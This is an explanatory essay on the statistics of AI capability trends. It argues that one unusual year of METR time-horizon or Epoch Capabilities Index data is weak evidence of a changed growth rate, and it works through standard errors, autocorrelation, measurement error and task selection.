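# Short-term noise in AI capability trends: what one year of data can and cannot show about the growth rate

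## The claim and the metrics it concerns

An AI capability metric is a number that represents how much an AI model can do, on a scale that also applies to models released years earlier or later. Researchers plot these numbers against the models' release dates and treat the slope of the line as the speed of AI progress. Forecasters extend the line to estimate when models will reach a higher level of ability. The slope varies somewhat from year to year, and after a fast or slow year, people often claim that the pace of progress has changed.

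In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compared that year's AI progress with the longer trend in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). His metric was the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR uses to express a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. He put its doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, which made growth in 2025 roughly 50% faster than the long-run pace. He wrote that the data also fitted a one-time bump when OpenAI released its model o3 that April, followed by growth closer to the historical average, and he did not conclude that the pace had changed permanently. He expected a doubling time of around 170 days over the next two years, about midway between the 2025 and long-run figures.

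One-year figures like these depend on choices that hardly matter over six years. Greenblatt dated models by public release, so o3 counts towards 2025. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so dating by announcement would have moved the bump into 2024. Using 2024 models alone, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) got a doubling time of 104 days, compared with Greenblatt's 185 for that year. Their METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the metric. They took the instability of such short fits as a reason not to extrapolate from them.

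The claim at issue is that a single unusual year, such as 2025, is weak evidence of a new underlying growth rate, meaning the rate at which a capability metric would grow without measurement error and temporary causes. Such a metric has many causes, including computing power, training methods, the timing of releases and the testers' choice of tasks. These do not all change together, so the metric grows unevenly even when nothing lasting has changed.

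A fast year is evidence of a new growth rate only to the extent that a new rate would produce such a year more often than the old rate would. The evidence is weak if the old rate would occasionally produce one too, but a single year might be nearly decisive for a metric that rarely strays from its trend line. For AI metrics, the error on a one-year slope is wide, so one year is weak evidence. The claim applies to slow years as well as fast ones, and it does not rule out that rates change.

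### Doubling times and the logarithmic scale

Anything that doubles at regular intervals gains more in each interval than in the one before. A horizon that goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 hours gains one hour, then two, then four. On an ordinary chart the curve bends upwards and seems to be speeding up at its right-hand end, whatever date the chart stops at. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same height, so steady exponential growth becomes a straight line and a change of rate becomes a bend. In symbols, if a horizon starts at h₀ and has doubling time d, then after time t

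h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d), and so log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + t/d.

The slope of the line is 1/d, the number of doublings per unit of time.

Growth rates are easier to compare as doublings per year than as doubling times. The number of doublings per year is 12 divided by the doubling time in months, so a doubling time of seven months gives 1.71 and four months gives 3.0. Doublings per year also average correctly, unlike doubling times. One year at each of those rates produces 4.71 doublings in two years, or one every 5.1 months, whereas averaging seven and four gives 5.5 months. Greenblatt's figures convert as follows, using 365 days instead of 12 months.

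| Period | Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 210 days | 1.74 | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 1.97 | 3.9-fold |
| 2025 | 135 days | 2.70 | 6.5-fold |

The step from 2024 to 2025 is about 0.7 of a doubling. If we measure growth from the last model of one year to the last model of the next, a final score about 66% too high would be enough to produce the entire step.

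### METR's time horizon

METR's original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the longer ones, writing custom code to make a financial testing tool run thirty times faster, takes eight hours. METR timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. It used the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length, and estimated the length where it had no timings. AI agents (models with tools such as a command line) then tried each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure.

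For every model, Kwa and colleagues next fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into one half. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the bracket is zero, so the model should succeed half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes. Because the curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale of task length, the same fit implies a success rate near 20% on tasks of about four hours.

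The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release date. For 2019 to early 2025, the fit gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it would take a person new to the project, such as a freelancer. It does not mean that a model works unattended for two hours. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This problem has grown as models have improved. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the capabilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

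The logarithmic axis gives every doubling of task length the same size, even though some doublings are harder for models than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Difficulty barely rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models crossing the 2-to-30-minute range would show several quick doublings even if they were improving no faster than before.

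### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which does not use human working time. It combines 41 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%, and scores near either end barely distinguish one model from another.

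Epoch AI compares the idea to chess ratings, where players and puzzles can share one scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation that connects them:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises with capability near that point. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

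The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using models tested on more than one benchmark to put the benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose one model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 30% on a new one, while a later model scores 60% on the new one and was never tested on the old one. The first model's results show that the new benchmark is harder, and the later model gets a higher capability score than the first. The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force scores to rise smoothly over time. Because it estimates everything together, new results can change the scores of old models.

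The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Capability C takes the place of the logarithm of the horizon in METR's equation, so steady progress again makes a straight line when the ECI is plotted on a linear axis. Epoch AI's *FAQ* equates a gain of 5 points with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. It also cautions that only a change in the slope is meaningful, not the slope's value in points per year.

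Growth rates for both metrics usually describe the frontier, the best score reached by any model released up to a given date. The frontier rises only when a new model beats the previous best. In Epoch AI's data as of September 2026, seven models raised it during 2025. Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 in July 2026 but did not raise it, because Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5 in June. A year of frontier data therefore contains only a handful of points, each with its own error and a date that depends on a company's release schedule.

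### Four kinds of deviation

If the latest year lies well above the old trend line, the cause may be only measurement error, the gap between a model's score and the ability the score should reflect. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the estimate of GPT-5's time horizon from 138 minutes to 214 by using a larger task suite and new testing software, although the model had not changed. In March 2026, METR also corrected a modelling mistake that had made the trend look steeper. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

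A transient factor, by contrast, is a real cause that raises or lowers growth for a while and then stops. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a possible example: reinforcement learning, the training of models by trial and error on tasks that a program can grade. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training accounts for a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company can quickly multiply a small share, but the share cannot exceed the whole budget.

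Greenblatt's bump at o3 would be a level shift, meaning a real and lasting one-time gain in ability, after which growth continues at the old rate.

Extrapolating a new pace indefinitely is justified only if it reflects a trend break, a lasting change in the underlying growth rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was still growing at the faster pace in June 2026.

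The four can look alike, as in this invented example. A time horizon has been doubling twice a year and is now 1 minute. On that trend it should be 4 minutes a year later, but the measured value is 8 minutes.

| What happened | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Doublings in each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual (for comparison) | 4 min | 16 min | 64 min | 2, 2, 2 |
| Measurement error in the first year's score only | 8 min | 16 min | 64 min | 3, 1, 2 |
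| Level shift of one doubling | 8 min | 32 min | 128 min | 3, 2, 2 |
| Transient factor that adds one doubling a year for two years | 8 min | 64 min | 256 min | 3, 3, 2 |
| Trend break to three doublings a year | 8 min | 64 min | 512 min | 3, 3, 3 |

After one year the scores are identical in all four cases, and no statistical method could tell the cases apart from these numbers alone. In the second year, measurement error can be identified because growth is unusually slow, and the level shift can be identified too. The transient factor and the trend break cannot be distinguished until the third year. By then, a forecaster who had projected three doublings a year from the first year's score would be exactly right if the cause was a trend break, and eight times too high if it was measurement error.

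In real series, every point has some error, so even the third year may not show which case occurred. A flaw in the task suite that raises the scores of all later models equally will look like a level shift, and a flaw whose effect grows with the models' ability will look like a trend break. A transient factor that lasts exactly one year produces the same scores as a level shift, while one that lasts five years would look like a trend break in any table this short. The table also doesn't show how likely each case is. Three of the four cases end at the old growth rate, but that follows from how the cases are defined. How often each case occurs depends on the metric's history and on what caused the jump.

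## How uncertain a one-year growth rate is

Suppose a capability metric grows at a constant underlying rate, and each model's score lands above or below the trend line by chance. A line fitted to one year of scores will then be somewhat too steep or too shallow. The standard error of the slope is the typical size of this error. It depends on how widely the scores scatter around the trend, how many there are, and how far apart in time they are.

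### The standard error of a slope

Let y be the base-2 logarithm of a score, so that one unit is one doubling, and let t be the release date in years. The trend is y = a + bt + e, where b is the true number of doublings per year and e is the error in a model's score, with standard deviation σ. The usual least-squares estimate of the slope is

b̂ = Σ(t − t̄)y / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average release date. Replacing y with a + bt + e gives

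b̂ = b + Σ(t − t̄)e / Σ(t − t̄)².

The last term is the mistake in the slope. Each error counts in proportion to its distance from the middle of the window, so a wrong score at either end tilts the line and a wrong score in the middle hardly matters. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the last term is

SE = σ / √Σ(t − t̄)².

The textbook OnlineStatBook gives the same formula, with an estimate of σ based on how far the points lie from the fitted line.

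For n evenly spaced releases over L years, the sum under the root is close to L²n/12 when n is large. With r releases a year, n is rL, and so

SE ≈ σ × √(12/r) / L^(3/2).

A longer window gives a more precise estimate of the growth rate because it spreads the dates further apart and contains more releases. Doubling its length cuts the standard error by a factor of about 2.8. Temperature records show a similar gain. *Separating signal and noise in atmospheric temperature changes* (Santer, 2011) reports that the ratio of the warming signal to natural variation was below 1 for ten-year trends and above 3.9 for 32-year trends. It concludes that detecting human influence on global temperature in the lower atmosphere takes at least 17 years of data.

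### A worked example

In this illustrative example, the true doubling time is 7 months, or 1.71 doublings a year, and scores scatter by 0.5 doublings around the trend line. A typical score is therefore about 40% too high or 30% too low. Six models come out at even intervals from the first day of the year to the last. Their squared distances from the middle of the year add up to 0.70, so the standard error of the estimated growth rate is 0.5/√0.70, or 0.60 doublings a year.

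About 95% of fitted slopes fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true slope. Here that range is 0.54 to 2.89 doublings a year, or one doubling every 22 months to one every 4.2 months. The table repeats the calculation for longer windows.

| Window | Releases | Standard error (doublings per year) | 95% of fitted slopes | 95% of fitted doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 | 0.60 | 0.54 to 2.89 | 4.2 to 22 months |
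| 2 years | 12 | 0.23 | 1.26 to 2.17 | 5.5 to 9.5 months |
| 3 years | 18 | 0.13 | 1.46 to 1.97 | 6.1 to 8.2 months |
| 6 years | 36 | 0.05 | 1.62 to 1.81 | 6.6 to 7.4 months |

Six releases a year is realistic. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR based its first suggestion that growth had sped up in 2024 on six data points. A scatter of 0.5 doublings is a rougher guess. METR reports that its confidence interval for a single model often extends a factor of two in each direction, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a doubling. But some of that error is common to all models and does not affect the slope.

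On these assumptions, Greenblatt's figure for 2025 is 1.6 standard errors above his long-run rate. About one year in twenty would look at least that fast even if the underlying rate hadn't changed. His estimate rose by about 0.7 doublings a year from 2024 to 2025, which is less than the standard error of 0.85 for the difference between two one-year slopes. But METR's original fit to 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 104 days, or 3.5 doublings a year. That is three standard errors above the long-run rate, and this much scatter would very rarely produce it. Greenblatt's estimate of 185 days for the same year could easily arise by chance.

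The example also assumes that the forecaster knows σ. Someone with only the six scores must estimate σ from their distances to the fitted line, and an estimate from so few points is unreliable. The standard correction replaces 1.96 with 2.78. Even if the estimated slope and σ happened to equal their true values, the 95% interval for the doubling time would then run from 3.6 months to about 18 years.

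### Errors that successive models share

The formula for the standard error holds only if the errors are independent, and for AI metrics they probably aren't. METR tests every model on largely the same tasks, so a quirk in tasks of a certain length affects all the models that reach that length at about the same time. Nguyen and Fithian found one such quirk, an easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

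Autocorrelation, written φ, is the correlation between one error and the next. It is zero for independent errors and close to 1 if each error nearly repeats the one before. An error that all the models in a window share moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that drifts, so that neighbouring models share it but distant ones do not, does change the slope. If scores are a little too low in spring and a little too high by autumn, the drift looks just like growth.

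Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, worked out the cost for records of ozone and ultraviolet radiation. They treated each error as φ times the previous error plus fresh noise. For the same overall scatter, the standard error then grows by a factor of approximately

√((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)),

which is 1.73 when φ is 0.5. Another way to express the loss is an effective sample size of n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ), the number of independent points that would be equally informative. At φ = 0.5, 36 releases are worth 12.

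*Statistical significance of trends and trend differences* (Santer, Wigley and colleagues, 2000) applied this correction to satellite measurements of temperature in the lower atmosphere from 1979 to 1993. The 60 seasonal averages held only about as much information as nine independent ones, so the 95% interval around the trend widened from ±0.09 to ±0.30 °C per decade.

Analysts who ignore autocorrelation will often find trends that don't exist. Kirchner (1996), in *Data Analysis Toolkit #11*, simulated 100-point series with no trend. With φ near 0.5, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one about 30% of the time.

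The factor of 1.73 is an approximation for long series and overstates the increase in standard error for short ones. In the worked example with φ = 0.5, the exact factor is 1.63 for 36 releases over six years but only 1.18 for six releases in one year, because much of the shared error moves all six scores up or down together without changing the slope. The one-year standard error rises from 0.60 to 0.70, and 95% of fitted doubling times fall between 3.9 and 36 months.

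But a forecaster with only those six scores would have trouble noticing the problem. The fitted line follows part of the drift, so the scores lie closer to it than to the true line, and the usual formula would typically give a standard error of about 0.45 instead of 0.70. Correcting for φ is also difficult, because estimates of φ from short series tend to be too low. Kirchner repeats a warning that even corrected intervals are unreliable when the effective sample size is below six. At φ = 0.5 and six releases a year, reaching an effective sample size of six takes three years of data.

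Even a good estimate of φ describes only one kind of shared error, in which each error depends directly on the one before it, and errors can persist longer than this implies. Cohn and Lins (2005) point out in *Naturally Trendy* that the statistical significance of a trend depends on subjective assumptions about the process behind the data.

### How many years it takes to detect a change

Weatherhead and colleagues also turned the calculation around and asked how many years of monthly data are needed to detect a trend of a given size. They counted a trend as detected when the estimate was more than twice its standard error, and they wanted a 90% chance of that happening. For a trend of ω₀ per year, the number of years is

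n* = [(3.3σ/|ω₀|) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3).

The 3.3 is the threshold of 2 plus a margin of about 1.3, so that the estimate exceeds the threshold nine times out of ten. The exponent is 2/3 because the standard error is inversely proportional to the record's length raised to the power 3/2. In one of their examples, a measurement varies by 10% from month to month and has a trend of 5% per decade. Detecting the trend takes 16.3 years if the errors are independent and 23.4 years if φ = 0.5.

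The same formula gives a rough answer for AI metrics if ω₀ stands for the change in the growth rate and the forecaster already knows the old rate. Suppose growth rises by one doubling a year, from 1.71 to 2.71, which shortens the doubling time from 7 months to 4.4. Six releases a year instead of twelve monthly measurements multiply σ by √2, from 0.5 to 0.71. With independent errors,

n* = (3.3 × 0.71 / 1)^(2/3) ≈ 1.8 years.

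With φ = 0.5, it would take 2.5 years. A rise half as large would take 2.8 years with independent errors and 4.0 years with φ = 0.5.

These waiting times are uncertain, mainly because φ is hard to estimate. For ozone measurements at Tateno in Japan, the formula gives 13.6 years, but Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that the 95% range would be 9 to 20 years if φ were estimated from only two years of data. The calculation for AI also assumes that the forecaster knows when the change began, and having to search for the date makes detection harder.

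A forecaster who trusts the old trend line can get an answer sooner by forcing the new line to start where the old one ended. In the worked example, this reduces the one-year standard error from 0.60 to 0.34. It assumes, however, that no level shift happened at the same time. If one did, like the bump that Greenblatt suspected at o3, it would appear in the fit as faster growth. Weatherhead and colleagues found that allowing for an unknown shift halfway through a record doubles the standard error of the slope and lengthens the wait for an answer by roughly half.

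### Where the window starts

The first and last scores in a window affect the slope most. If the first of the six scores in the example is 0.5 doublings too low, the fitted slope rises by 0.36 doublings per year, and the doubling time appears to be 5.8 months instead of 7. The same error at the start of the six-year window raises the slope by only 0.01.

If the window is chosen in advance, a low start is no more likely than a high one, and the standard error already allows for both. Choosing the start after looking at the data can exaggerate growth, for instance if the window begins with the last weak model before a jump. This selection can also happen unintentionally, because people tend to announce a new pace after a fast year. Among six separate years from the worked example, all with a true doubling time of 7 months, the fastest will on average show about 2.5 doublings, which is a doubling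 time of less than 5 months.

Long records contain many such stretches. Climate Data Guide's *Trend Analysis* notes that the global temperature record since 1850 includes declines lasting 10 to 15 years, despite undeniable long-term warming. The end of a window can matter as much as its start. In the satellite data that Santer and colleagues studied, adding 1998 to the 1979–1997 record changed the trend from −0.01 to +0.06 °C per decade. They attribute much of this sensitivity to El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific, and to where in its cycle a window begins and ends.

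METR's results also depend on the starting year. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three starting years, using both its old and new task suites.

| Models released since | Old suite | New suite | Change in doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 0.0 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | +0.6 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | +0.8 |

The new suite made the recent trend steeper and left the longest one unchanged, but this comparison somewhat overstates how well the two suites agree, because METR reused its old scores for the three earliest models. In both columns, growth looks faster the later the window starts. A real acceleration would produce this pattern, but a forecaster who quotes the 89 days is relying on the window most sensitive to the choice of tasks. METR gave no confidence interval for that figure. Its intervals for the longer windows show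 how much the results might vary with another set of tasks, but not how much a different handful of releases would have changed the slope.

### Turning a slope into a doubling time

Errors in a slope are equally likely to be high or low, but the doubling time is 12 divided by the slope, so its interval extends further above the best estimate than below it. In the worked example, a slope that is 1.17 doublings a year too high shortens the doubling time from 7 months to 4.2, while a slope that is too low by the same amount lengthens it to 22. The midpoint of that range is about 13 months, well above the best estimate of 7. The long upper tail does not mean that a slowdown is more likely than a speed-up.

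*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) estimates that the number of parameters in frontier models doubled every 8.9 months between 2010 and 2024, with a 95% interval of 7.2 to 11.6 months. The interval extends 1.7 months below the estimate and 2.7 months above it. In doublings per year, the estimate is 1.35 and both limits are about 0.32 away.

With one year of data, the estimated doubling time can have no upper limit. Suppose the fitted slope is 1.0 doubling a year, which is not unusual in the worked example. The 95% interval for the slope then runs from −0.17 to 2.17. The top of that interval corresponds to a doubling time of 5.5 months, but the interval also includes zero growth, for which the doubling time is infinite. It is safer to do the statistics in doublings per year and convert only the final result.

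All these intervals assume that the true trend is a straight line on a log scale. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's newer data, found a doubling time of 4.3 months on that assumption, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. Three other shapes fitted the data about equally well. The straight line reached a one-month time horizon in September 2028 on average, a steadily accelerating curve reached it in November 2027, and a curve that levels off almost never reached it.

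### What more frequent releases can fix

If companies released models more often, the independent part of the error would average out faster and one delayed launch would matter less. In the worked example, 12 releases in a year instead of six would reduce the standard error from 0.60 to 0.46, and 24 would reduce it to 0.34. The standard error falls slowly because the releases still span only one year. Matching the precision of the six-year window would take almost 1,400 releases in one year.

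When models share errors, extra releases within the year may barely reduce the standard error. Models released close together have similar errors, and Kirchner notes that closely spaced samples are largely redundant. Suppose the errors of neighbouring models in the six-release year have a correlation of 0.5, and that the correlation fades steadily as the time between releases grows. With the best possible weighting of the scores, the standard error is 0.68, and it would still be 0.68 with an unlimited number of releases in the same year.

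Better measurement also has a limit, because some of the variation is real. *The relative importance of random error and observation frequency in detecting trends* (Whiteman, Vermeesch and colleagues, 2011) estimated that detecting a trend in water vapour high in the atmosphere would take at least 12 years, even with perfect instruments and under the most optimistic scenarios, because the water vapour itself fluctuates. Likewise, if a new training method speeds up AI progress for only one year, all of that year's models will benefit, and testing more of them will not reveal that the speedup is temporary.

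## Measurement error in capability scores

Part of the scatter around a trend line comes from error in measuring the models. METR publishes an estimate of this error with each time horizon. When it first tested Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, it reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval spans 3.5 doublings, or about two years of progress at one doubling every seven months. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that he could not tell whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

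METR calculates the confidence intervals for its time horizons by bootstrapping. It draws a random sample of task families from its suite, with repeats allowed, then does the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. The interval shows how much a horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite. It leaves out errors in the human timings and in the choice of curve.

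In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) did not take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. She attributed its wide interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, to a nearly saturated benchmark. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a minimum of 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings |
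|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | New | 3.6 min | 1.6 to 7.5 min | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | New | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | New | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | New | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 3.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | New | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 2.7 |

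The growth rate is less uncertain than these intervals suggest, because the models share part of the error. Kwa thinks comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual horizon estimates, but still too imprecise to show whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the last.

### Sources of error in a time horizon

METR's early 2026 suite has about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and none takes over 30, so a few tasks can decide a strong model's horizon. In March 2026, METR recalculated the horizons without the 34 publicly available tasks. Most changed by 5–10%, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half of its attempts on four of them,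 while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is just very good at this type of problem. Whatever the cause, the difference is 0.7 of a doubling, or five months of progress at the long-run pace.

Repeating the same tasks reduces measurement error less than adding new ones. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time. If the attempts were independent, METR's curve would predict about 60%.

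The human timings add further error. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. Its March analysis suggests that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging four timings would reduce the factor of three to about 1.7, but most long tasks have no human timings.

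Noise in the recorded task times inflates the horizons of models that can solve the longest tasks, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too high. METR estimated this bias by adding extra noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction lowered the best models' horizons by roughly 30%, although METR could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. It made little difference to models before Opus 4.5.

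The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. A logistic curve implies that a model with a horizon of several hours will almost never fail a task of a few minutes. Models occasionally do, and these failures make the fitted curve shallower. With few very long tasks to constrain it, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR demonstrated this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Other reasonable curves reduce recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

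These problems all get worse as models get closer to passing every task in the suite. A model that passed every task would have no finite horizon, because the fit would keep improving as the horizon grew. For a model that passes nearly every task, the estimate depends on a handful of failures. If some of those failures come from broken or unfair tasks, better models cannot eliminate them, and growth will appear to slow even if it has not.

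### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

An error can make every measured horizon wrong and still leave the estimated growth rate correct. Let x be the base-2 logarithm of a model's true horizon and m the measured value.

- If m = x + c for every model, the trend line moves up or down by c and its slope does not change.
- If m = (1 + k)x + c, the error grows with task length and measured growth is 1 + k times true growth.
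- If m = x + kt + c, the error grows with the release date t and adds k doublings a year to the slope.

If all of METR's human times were ten times too long, every horizon would be 3.3 doublings too high. The trend would reach any given horizon 23 months too early, but the doubling time would still be right.

Suppose the listed task times are correct up to two hours, but the error then grows until tasks listed at eight hours really take four. As models progress from a true horizon of two hours to one of four, the chart shows two doublings instead of one, so progress during that period appears twice as fast as it is. Over six years containing about ten real doublings, the same error adds only one extra doubling.

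Long-run growth rates are much more reliable than recent ones. Kwa argues that because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, even errors that depend on length would barely affect the long-run doubling time. He also passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of the longer tasks, most of which have no human timings, could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

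METR's method of fitting the trend makes growth estimates from short windows more vulnerable to measurement error. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* explains that METR fits an ordinary least-squares line to the horizons, which gives an uncertain horizon the same weight as a precise one. In a window that ends with the newest models, the least certain scores are at the end, where they affect the slope most.

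### What happened when the estimates changed

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 revision of January 2026 shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The estimated post-2023 doubling time fell by 20%, from 165 to 131 days, so the growth rate rose by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8 doublings per year. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but that figure is the reduction in doubling time.

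| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −0.6 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +0.1 |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +0.1 |

On the new task suite, the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend line became steeper. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the estimates doubled 4.0 times on the old suite and 5.9 times on the new one. METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small part to its new testing software. It thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

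METR's update gave faster growth estimates after remeasuring existing models, so the revision was not evidence that development had sped up since the previous estimate. *METR Time Horizons*, the LessWrong post that put growth at ten times a year, presents the faster estimates as the update's most relevant news for people who follow AI. METR changed its tasks again for the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, and comparing growth rates across that change requires the same caution.

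The correction of March 2026 also affected the slope of the trend. METR's software had mistakenly applied regularisation, a penalty on steep curves, which made all the curves too shallow. This tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. The largest cut to a recent model's 50% horizon was about 20%, or 0.3 doublings. If the horizon of the last of six models in a one-year window were too high by that amount, and the others were correct, the slope would be too high by 0.23 doublings a year.

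*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) tested how much the estimated growth rate depends on METR's practice of treating each task's human time as exactly known. That practice ignores people who failed the task, the uncertainty of an average of a few timings, and the guesswork behind times for tasks that nobody completed. Allowing for these problems changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which is at most about three weeks for a doubling time of seven months.

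The horizons themselves were much less certain. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's speed and another's would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Most of this uncertainty affects the level of the trend rather than its growth rate. Even if the oldest model's horizon rose by 28% and the newest model's by 47%, the trend would gain only 0.2 doublings over its whole length.

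METR may have given harder tasks to stronger engineers, who would have finished them sooner than the people who timed the easier tasks would have. The long tasks would then look too short, and METR would underestimate growth. Noise in task lengths has the opposite effect, and nobody yet knows which bias is larger. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR assigned tasks this way, and asked METR for the necessary data.

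The reanalysis varied the human times but kept the same tasks, so its 10% limit doesn't conflict with the larger change in January. In its March analysis, METR also ranks task selection as the main source of uncertainty, ahead of the statistical choices.

### Benchmark selection and training towards benchmarks

The ECI uses no human timings and so avoids the errors in them, but its growth rate depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes. The index gives each model a single capability score, although models improve faster at some skills than at others. Suppose coding scores rise by 3 points a year and scores on other skills rise by 1. An index that weights the two equally will rise by 2 points a year. If new benchmarks increase the weight of coding to three quarters, the index will rise by 2.5 points a year, even though models are not improving faster at coding or at the other skills.

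Refitting the index with the new benchmarks might not remove this effect, because old models often have no results on them or score too close to zero to be informative. The early part of the trend then still reflects the old mix of skills, while the recent part reflects the new one. Anthropic faces the same problem with its own version of the ECI.

Epoch AI acknowledges a related limit to its finding that capabilities accelerated. Few benchmarks cover a long enough range of models to test for a change of pace, and those it used lean towards programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, so the fields are natural targets for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without easy checks.

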